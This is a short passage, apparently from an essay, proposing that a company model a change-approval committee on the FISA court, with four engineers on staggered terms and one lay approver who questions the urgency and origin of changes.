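FISC is a reasonable model for such a committee. Its judges serve at most seven years, and one to three leave in a typical year. They must come from at least seven judicial circuits, and at least three must live near Washington so that somebody can handle emergencies. The company could appoint its four engineers on similar staggered terms and draw one approver from the general pool to sit with them. She couldn't judge the code, but she could ask why a change is urgent, who asked for it and whether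 the engineers have refused it before.
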